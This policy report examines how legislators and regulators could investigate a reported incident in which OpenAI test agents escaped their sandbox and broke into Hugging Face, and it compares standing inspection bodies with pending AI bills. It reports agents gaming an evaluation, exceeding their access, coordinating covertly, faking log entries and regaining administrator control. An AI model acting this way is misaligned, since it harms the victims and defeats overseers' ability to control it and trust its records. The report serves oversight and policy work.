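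On 3 August the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee also requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The next day 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own account. Hawley sent 16 questions, and Richard Blumenthal sent a separate list that covered the restrictions on outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

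Only one of these officials used a binding order. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced on 24 August that he had subpoenaed OpenAI (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). No result of the subpoena appears to be public yet.

### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. (The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 2 September, but Casar's own follow-up gives 31 August.) Neither company released its logs.

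OpenAI mostly referred the Democrats to material it and others had already published, and Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". That was a little harsh with regard to the events of July, because the technical report OpenAI had published on 26 August gives a timeline accurate to the minute. It records that the agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and that OpenAI's staff did not connect them to that attack until 20 July.

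The complaint is much stronger on everything else. Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how often its models had previously reached the internet without permission, the reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident. OpenAI had explained one event in detail but said little about whether there were others like it.

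Anthropic's reply had a similar gap. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar (2026) could not tell which models or months those runs covered, so he could not judge whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic also did not answer his question about how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He gave both companies a new deadline of 15 September. Neither appears to have released its logs since.

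### Matching the questions to records

The table sorts 22 of OpenAI's 23 questions by the main record needed to answer each one. The remaining question is a request for promises about the future, which no record could supply.

| What the Democrats asked | Number of questions | Record that would answer it | Who holds it | Power that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | 5 | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, the messages they exchanged, network logs | OpenAI; Hugging Face and other victims for their own systems | Congressional or state subpoena; search warrant |
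| How often something similar had happened | 3 | Incident files, and a search of older logs | OpenAI | Subpoena for existing records; a regulator's order for a written report |
| What staff knew and did | 6 | Alerts, messages, minutes, and the staff's own testimony | OpenAI, its employees and its board | Subpoena and depositions |
| How OpenAI had rated and protected the models | 5 | Test results, risk classifications, release decisions | OpenAI | Subpoena; an EU information demand for models on sale |
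| Why the agents did it, and what remains unknown | 3 | Training records, a preserved copy of the model, new tests | OpenAI | Subpoena for the records; no clear power for a committee to order tests |

An investigator should get evidence of the agents' actions from other companies as well as OpenAI. Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack, and JFrog has logs of its work on the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software. Comparing these logs with OpenAI's would show whether anything was missing from OpenAI's.

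Counting earlier incidents is harder because a subpoena for documents generally requires a company to hand over existing records, not write new ones. If OpenAI never counted how often its models got out of bounds, it has no count to produce. The FTC can order a company to write a report, but it would have to show that consumer protection law covers an internal test. A committee could instead demand the underlying logs and count the incidents itself, or question an engineer under oath about how to count them.

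Questions about staff are the best place to start, because OpenAI's account already gives the dates. According to the technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that another team had seen the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with the Artifactory security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report for including none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning.

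A subpoena could name the 27 June alert file, the May team's messages and the incident file opened on 5 July. It could also cover the papers of the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses the company's frontier models. These are probably hundreds of documents rather than millions. Deposing whoever was on call on 27 June would establish why the test continued.

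The risk classifications also matter legally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. The House Democrats wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated high risk for hacking without some of the safeguards the framework requires. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model could not act alone for long periods. Because SB 53 makes such published frameworks binding, California's attorney general could demand the classification papers to find out whether OpenAI had followed its framework in July.

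### Why the agents did it

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked for METR and Redwood Research, give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents already had the answer by cheating but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI's version of the test never ran that check.

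This explains the immediate motive but not why the model would go so far. OpenAI says cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced some of the cheating. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not check this account. A committee could subpoena the training records, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and ask experts to repeat OpenAI's analysis.

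Investigators cannot answer some questions from records. Anthropic classified its three incidents as operational failures because, it said, its models had wrongly believed the internet was simulated. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, but the House Democrats cited Anthropic's own research showing that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. In question 16 of their letter, they asked whether Anthropic had looked for the belief in other ways. A developer can use probes, which are tools for finding signs of a belief in a model's internal calculations. It can also rerun the test with one detail changed, such as by adding clear evidence that the internet is real, and see whether the model stops. Anthropic replied that it had done follow-up experiments but, according to Casar, said very little about their results.

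A committee could subpoena those results, but it could not easily order an experiment that Anthropic had chosen not to run, or one on OpenAI's prototype. Wijk and colleagues could not query the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The European Commission's power to evaluate models probably doesn't cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A committee might argue that a model's weights are a document and subpoena a copy, but it would have nowhere safe to run them.

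Private litigants are better placed because Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material that the other side holds. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could ask a judge to let its experts test the prototype under supervision. The judge might refuse because of the danger or the cost, and no court is known to have ordered such a test on a frontier model.

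Anyone who wants to repeat the July experiment would need OpenAI to have kept copies of the old software, the tasks and the prompts as well as the model's weights. The behaviour arose when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with access to a flawed version of Artifactory and a set of partly impossible tasks. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory and ExploitGym from its research systems.

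### Records that vanish or change

OpenAI altered some of the evidence before anyone outside asked for it. On 5 July it took the damaged Artifactory system offline and then built a new one, which cleared the agents' message board. It kept the old system's storage, so the messages may be recoverable. From 20 July it wiped and reinstalled machines that the agents had taken over, which is normal after a break-in but destroys any data that nobody has copied.

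The attorneys general wrote on 4 August, 15 days after those repairs began. ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, states that they asked OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach. OpenAI probably already had a duty to preserve them, because American courts expect companies to keep evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. It is less clear that the duty applied on 5 July, when staff had found a compromise of OpenAI's own Artifactory system but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun.

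A law could fix this by making developers keep test logs for a set period whether or not anything seems wrong, and the period would have to be long. The earliest known sign of trouble at OpenAI is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 91 days before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost that entry the day before it made the link. Anthropic's earliest incident, also in April, went unnoticed for about three months.

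An investigator of an AI incident also has to allow for records that the agents have falsified. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the faked entries they found were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator control of Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board for its investigation, so they could have edited the board. Developers can reduce this risk by sending a second copy of each log to a system that the agents cannot reach. Without that copy, the victims' logs are the best check.

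### Too much to read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If they averaged two million tokens each, the set would total 2.6 billion, or roughly two billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person about 65 working years. The messages are also hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

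AI tools can greatly shorten this work. OpenAI allowed the outside team to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, a rate at which a model could take in 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. The three researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and write up what they found, and they say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without such help.

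The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it drew up a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it was misleading them.

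Investigators could use a different developer's model, but that would give OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. A model with public weights, running on a government computer, would avoid that problem but would be less capable. Either way, they would need to measure the model's errors. American courts have accepted software-assisted document review since 2012, when a federal judge in New York approved it in a discrimination case, with people checking random samples of what the software had rejected. A committee could do the same, and could plant a few known examples among the transcripts to see whether the tool found them. It should also have a person read the original passage before anyone uses it to accuse a witness.

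Congress would need technical staff for this, and most committees have few. The three specialists on the outside team spent six days at OpenAI, questioned nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. A committee could borrow experts from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, or hire a non-profit such as METR. It should also subpoena an engineer who can explain the files, since the transcripts did not record when each action took place and the researchers had to reconstruct the times.

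### Who chooses what investigators see

OpenAI limited the outside team's examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start date as 7 July, when nearly all the transcripts the team read begin.) OpenAI also chose the first 285 or so transcripts.

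The company then did more than the terms required. When the team pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search, some of which the team already had. Wijk and colleagues write that this greatly strengthened their report. To test how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages.

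The investigators could do this only because OpenAI agreed. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. They admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

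Even when a committee has a subpoena, the company will still run the searches, so the committee should first demand an index of all test runs from April to July. It should then choose which transcripts it wants, some of them at random. It could also ask a senior engineer to swear that the index is complete.

### Lawyers and the internal review

OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". OpenAI could therefore claim privilege over CrowdStrike's reports if a committee or regulator demanded them.

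A claim that OpenAI's investigation is legally protected from disclosure might fail. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. OpenAI used its investigation to rebuild its systems and write a public report, so a court might reach the same conclusion. Other courts have been more willing to protect such investigations, and the dispute could take months.

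An investigator can avoid most of it by asking for the underlying logs and messages instead, but would then have to repeat CrowdStrike's work. A legislature could spare future investigators this problem by requiring developers to file a factual account of each serious incident, separate from any legal advice.

### Dangerous content

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish its logs, and OpenAI had good reason to refuse. The transcripts show how the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. They also contain stolen passwords and material from Hugging Face's private files. Even after the affected companies had fixed the flaws, other attackers might learn the method from the transcripts.

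None of this would justify withholding the logs from a committee that agreed to read them in private. Casar could have made his request harder to refuse by offering this. The committee could then publish a version with the dangerous parts removed and a reason for each removal. If OpenAI had shared details with intelligence agencies, some of the correspondence might be classified. The congressional intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff for such papers, but the executive branch decides what is classified and could use that power to obstruct a chair from the other party.

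### Users' conversations

Privacy is a weaker objection in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The objection would be stronger in an inquiry into how ChatGPT treats its users. A copyright case has shown how a court might handle it.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI normally deleted those within 30 days and objected that the order broke its promises to users. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

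The parties next disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The news publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later tried to supply only the conversations it found relevant through its own searches. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and on 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. A large random sample protected users better than full disclosure would have, and it stopped the company from choosing the evidence. But removing names does not fully protect users, because people tell chatbots other things that could identify them. The order also could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted before May 2025.

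The demand to preserve President Trump's conversations with Grok may also have come too late. An official's account of a December 2025 meeting prompted it. According to the official, who was there, Trump spent hours questioning Grok in Elon Musk's presence. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, reports that Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, released their letter on 30 October, about ten months after the meeting. If someone deleted the conversation at the time and the company erased its copy a month later, there has been nothing left to preserve since early 2026.

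Raskin and Garcia addressed the letter to Trump, who may not control the record. If the prompts went through Musk's account, the conversation would be in Musk's history and on his company's servers. Anyone who wants to preserve a chat should write to the person who typed the prompts, the account owner and the company that runs the chatbot, ideally on the same day.

### Fourteen months and the next model

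The House Democrats' letter mentions a model that OpenAI released in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was in public use by July. On 26 August OpenAI still called Astra its upcoming model, and by 17 November it had released both GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting only these four, OpenAI released a new model about every three months. Anthropic moved at a similar pace. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 91 days after Casar asked about Mythos 5.

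Backpage resisted a Senate subpoena for 434 days, from 7 July 2015 until the Supreme Court refused further delay on 13 September 2016. At one release every 91 days, OpenAI would release four or five models in that time. The court stage alone took 168 days, long enough for nearly two releases. If a new chair signed a subpoena on 15 February 2027 and OpenAI resisted for as long as Backpage did, the committee would get its documents in late April 2028, 21 months after the break-in.

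Evidence about why staff let the test continue would still be useful in 2028 for writing rules or deciding who was responsible. Evidence about training would also be useful if developers were still using similar methods, but evidence about whether a particular model was safe to release would be almost useless by then.

The House Democrats had asked, in Question 20, whether OpenAI's forthcoming models belonged to the same family as those involved in the incident. Sixteen days later, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that on 19 July agents running another internal model, from Astra's family, had regained administrator access to its systems. It added that the final stages of this model's training differed from Astra's. Public pressure may have helped bring this out before Astra's release, which a contested subpoena could not have done. But without test results for both models, outsiders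 could not check how much the difference in training mattered.

A committee that wanted those results before the next release would need a narrow request. It could demand the alignment tests for the two models and the document that approved Astra's release, give OpenAI two weeks to comply, and leave the transcripts for a later subpoena. OpenAI could still refuse, but it would have a harder time arguing that the request was too broad, and the committee could spend its first weeks preparing to go to court instead of negotiating over search terms.

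## Proposals for permanent investigators with a right of access

A congressional committee that wanted to know why OpenAI let its July test continue would have to borrow experts, negotiate over search terms, and start again if its chair's party lost the majority. Bank examiners, accident investigators and treaty inspectors are permanent and already have access by law or treaty. Three proposals in Congress would create permanent investigators with a similar right of access to frontier AI developers.

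The biggest difference is that a standing body can investigate at any time, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Its staff get to know a company's systems, and fixed confidentiality rules mean they don't have to negotiate over each sensitive file. Some standing bodies can also order a company to change what it is doing, which a legislative committee cannot. Few have all of these advantages, and their records are mixed.

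### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Federal law requires an on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, and the OCC keeps a team in the offices of the largest banks all year. Examiners read internal risk reports, check samples of loans and meet the managers responsible. The law lets them look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath, even if they do not suspect wrongdoing.

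When examiners find a weakness, they usually first tell the bank privately to fix it. The OCC can then issue a binding order, impose a fine or remove a manager. Banks are not allowed to publish what examiners tell them, partly because bad news could make customers rush to withdraw their money. Since 2006, a statute has let a bank show its supervisor a privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could give a regulator CrowdStrike's reports on the Hugging Face break-in without having to hand them to anyone who sued.

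There is reasonable evidence that this kind of supervision works. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district got more attention than similar banks in districts with bigger banks. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, but grew as fast and earned as much. This was not a randomised experiment, but there is no comparable evidence that legislative hearings improve companies.

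Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review by the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank. The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they found.

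### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which opened in 1998, investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Both can enter the site and subpoena witnesses and records, but they can't fine a company or order it to change anything. They publish what they think caused the accident and recommend how to prevent another.

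Neither the NTSB nor the CSB decides who is legally at fault. Nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and a similar ban covers the CSB's conclusions and recommendations. The hope is that engineers will speak more freely if a jury will never hear what the board concluded about their employer. But courts often admit the factual records that NTSB investigators compile, plaintiffs can question the same engineers themselves, and the bans do not mention criminal cases. It is also hard to tell how much the bans increase candour, since nobody can see what witnesses would have said without them.

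The NTSB lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions help gather facts because they know the equipment, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers. An AI board would need similar help. The outside team that examined OpenAI's transcripts depended on the company's researchers to explain them.

The investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows how such a board deals with an uncooperative company. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. A month later the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel appeared to have been missing. In March its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 members of the crew that worked on the doors. Boeing supplied the names after the hearing. The NTSB had subpoena power throughout, but a public complaint to Congress seems to have got the names faster. Boeing also said it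 believed nobody had recorded the panel's removal, in which case neither a subpoena nor a complaint could have produced a record.

The CSB has had more trouble with companies that refuse outright. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, its owner, Transocean, argued that the board had no authority over an offshore rig and withheld material the board had subpoenaed. The board needed the Justice Department to take Transocean to court, and an appeals court did not rule in the board's favour until September 2014. A permanent body can therefore lose as much time as a Senate subcommittee did with Backpage if its statute leaves its authority unclear.

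### Treaty inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors regularly visit the sites that a state has declared, measure the material there and compare it with the state's accounts. If the state's explanations leave too much in doubt, the agency can call for a special inspection of other places.

The agency appears to have used this power only twice. In 1992 Romania invited inspectors to examine plutonium work done under its fallen dictatorship. The other case was North Korea, where samples from routine inspections in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites that probably held nuclear waste, which could have settled the question. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the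 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council but could not enter the sites without the country's consent.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Tuwaitha complex near Baghdad and accounted for the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while scientists elsewhere in the complex worked on a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but each state decides whether to accept it. Someone inspecting an AI developer who saw only the models and tests the developer had listed could also miss undeclared work.

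The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection power on paper. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Three quarters of the executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if they find the demand frivolous or abusive. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival, but can then keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours.

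No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so would have to accuse another state openly, might reveal its intelligence and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. By contrast, inspectors making routine inspections had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. An AI regulator that could enter a company only after declaring it dangerous might also be reluctant to use its power, because doing so would be an accusation.

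The convention also lets states protect secrets during inspections. Under its "managed access" rules, a state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. AI inspectors could similarly test a model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy.

### The three American proposals

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who would look inside AI developers.

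| Proposal | Who examines the developer | What a developer risks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A licensed private organisation that the developer hires | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order, in the July version | July version in committee; revised version published in November |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Private verification organisations | No permission to release the model | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December |
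| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, a blocked release and liability for harm to others | Discussion draft published on 2 December |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan's November revision lets states go further than the federal rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

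The July version would require a "very large" developer to hire an independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records "at any time", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). To qualify as "very large", a developer would need to have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

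The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day for refusing the verifier a file would take less than 4 per cent of revenue, while a fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would take more than a third.

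The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also require reports on incidents that harmed nobody. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law requires death or injury. Developers would have to report within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare intrusion would probably have qualified, though the bill's list of definitions does not explain what losing control means, and a company's lawyers could dispute it.

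The new officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. A company that spent billions on research but sold nothing would be exempt from most of these duties, because even the lower "large" category requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending.

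Schiff announced his bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would turn the regulator into a licensing authority, and a developer would need its approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that withholds documents subpoenaed by a committee gains time to release its next model, but one that withholds them from a licensing authority could delay its own release. The pressure to comply would be weaker for a model the developer planned to use only internally. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not mention a start date or the size of any fines.

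The SAFE AI Act is closest to bank examination. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would impose civil penalties and allow emergency orders against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models by agreement, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, Hashim and colleagues report.

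Because Maloy is a Republican, this is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not start work until September 2028. OpenAI has recently released a model roughly every three months, and at that pace it would have released about six more by then.

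None of these proposals can become law quickly, because the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and any bill that passes will need President Trump's signature or a veto override. Developers may face outside auditors sooner. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and California has proposed independent monitors in AI laboratories. However, auditors hired to meet the White House deadline will have only the access they get through their contracts with the companies or through government pressure.

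### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to serve as a permanent investigator but lacks the powers. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests models under voluntary agreements. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make such agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. No bill to make these changes appears to have reached Parliament.

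A useful statute would let the institute require access to a model before release, with its safeguards removed if necessary, and demand the developer's own test results. It would also need to cover models that a company uses only internally. These powers would matter most for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, since the institute could not enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

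The EU, by contrast, gave its AI Office legal powers to examine models while only about 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Britain could probably start faster, since writing a power into law takes less time than recruiting 100 specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

### Would routine access have stopped the July break-in?

Supporters of permanent access say legislators and the public now learn about dangerous incidents only after something has gone wrong. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, said OpenAI's break-in was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside every company.

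An examiner at OpenAI could have seen the warning signs of May and June and asked why the test was still running. OpenAI's own staff saw these signs and misjudged them. The examiner's main advantage over them would have been that she had no model to ship, but she would still have needed to understand what the agents were doing and to reach someone who could stop the test.

The agents broke out during a test of a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so evaluators who started work only when a model was about to go into use, even internally, might have arrived too late. The July FRONTIER bill would have been better in this respect, because the verifier could look at records at any time and the secretary's emergency orders could stop a model's development. Even so, a test that seemed routine to OpenAI might not have seemed like an imminent catastrophe to the verifier.

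Examiners also need a standard to measure against. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The lack of established methods is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it is a weaker argument against access. Examiners who can read incident logs would learn a great deal without an agreed score, and would be well placed to develop better tests.

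### Capture by industry

People who work beside a company every day may come to see its problems as the company does. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. In the recordings, published in 2014, her colleagues worry about how to question a deal without seeming too hostile to Goldman. The New York Fed denied that her dismissal was connected to her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

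Systematic evidence suggests that an examiner's employer affects how strict the examiner is. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at many state-chartered American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state regulators were more lenient, banks failed more often. The study found no sign that state examiners were trying to win jobs at the banks, and linked their leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. Governments that see AI as a source of growth could also be tempted to treat its developers leniently.

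Whether a company can choose its supervisor also matters. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which replaced the OCC as its supervisor with a smaller agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar risk by letting each developer hire its own verification organisation. To limit this risk, the July version would require the organisations to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and would have Congress's audit agency report on them every year. A simpler protection would be for the regulator to assign the verifier and bill the developer.

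Developers can also influence the law. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The criticism that developers would pay their own evaluators also applies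 to the July FRONTIER bill, which lets developers pay their compliance auditors.

### Leaks, costs and political pressure

Giving more people access increases the risk of a leak or theft. In April 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had reportedly had access since 2023. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly cut back what they sent the agency electronically. Arms inspectors have also been targeted. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the network of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

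A stolen frontier model could do more damage than stolen emails, so a regulator should avoid keeping copies of the model. Examiners can instead work at the company on its machines, as resident bank examiners often do. An examiner could still pass on what she learns, but a developer already accepts this risk with hundreds of its own employees.

Cost is a weaker objection. The OCC spends more than $1 billion a year, but it supervises about 1,000 institutions, which fund it through fees. An AI inspectorate would cover far fewer companies. If it cost $150 million a year, about as much as the NTSB, and six developers split that equally, each would pay $25 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the average annual AI spending at which the July bill would class a company as a "very large" developer. A small agency, however, can be easy to close. The CSB costs about $14 million a year, and in 2025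 the Trump administration proposed shutting it down.

The danger of political misuse is more serious because examiners work in secret. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, sent banks about two dozen letters asking them to pause or hold back on cryptocurrency business. The public learned their contents only after a lawsuit. The corporation had grounds for caution, since two banks with many cryptocurrency customers closed in March 2023. But outsiders could not judge whether it was managing risk or punishing an industry. An AI examiner could likewise complain to a developer in private about a chatbot's politics.

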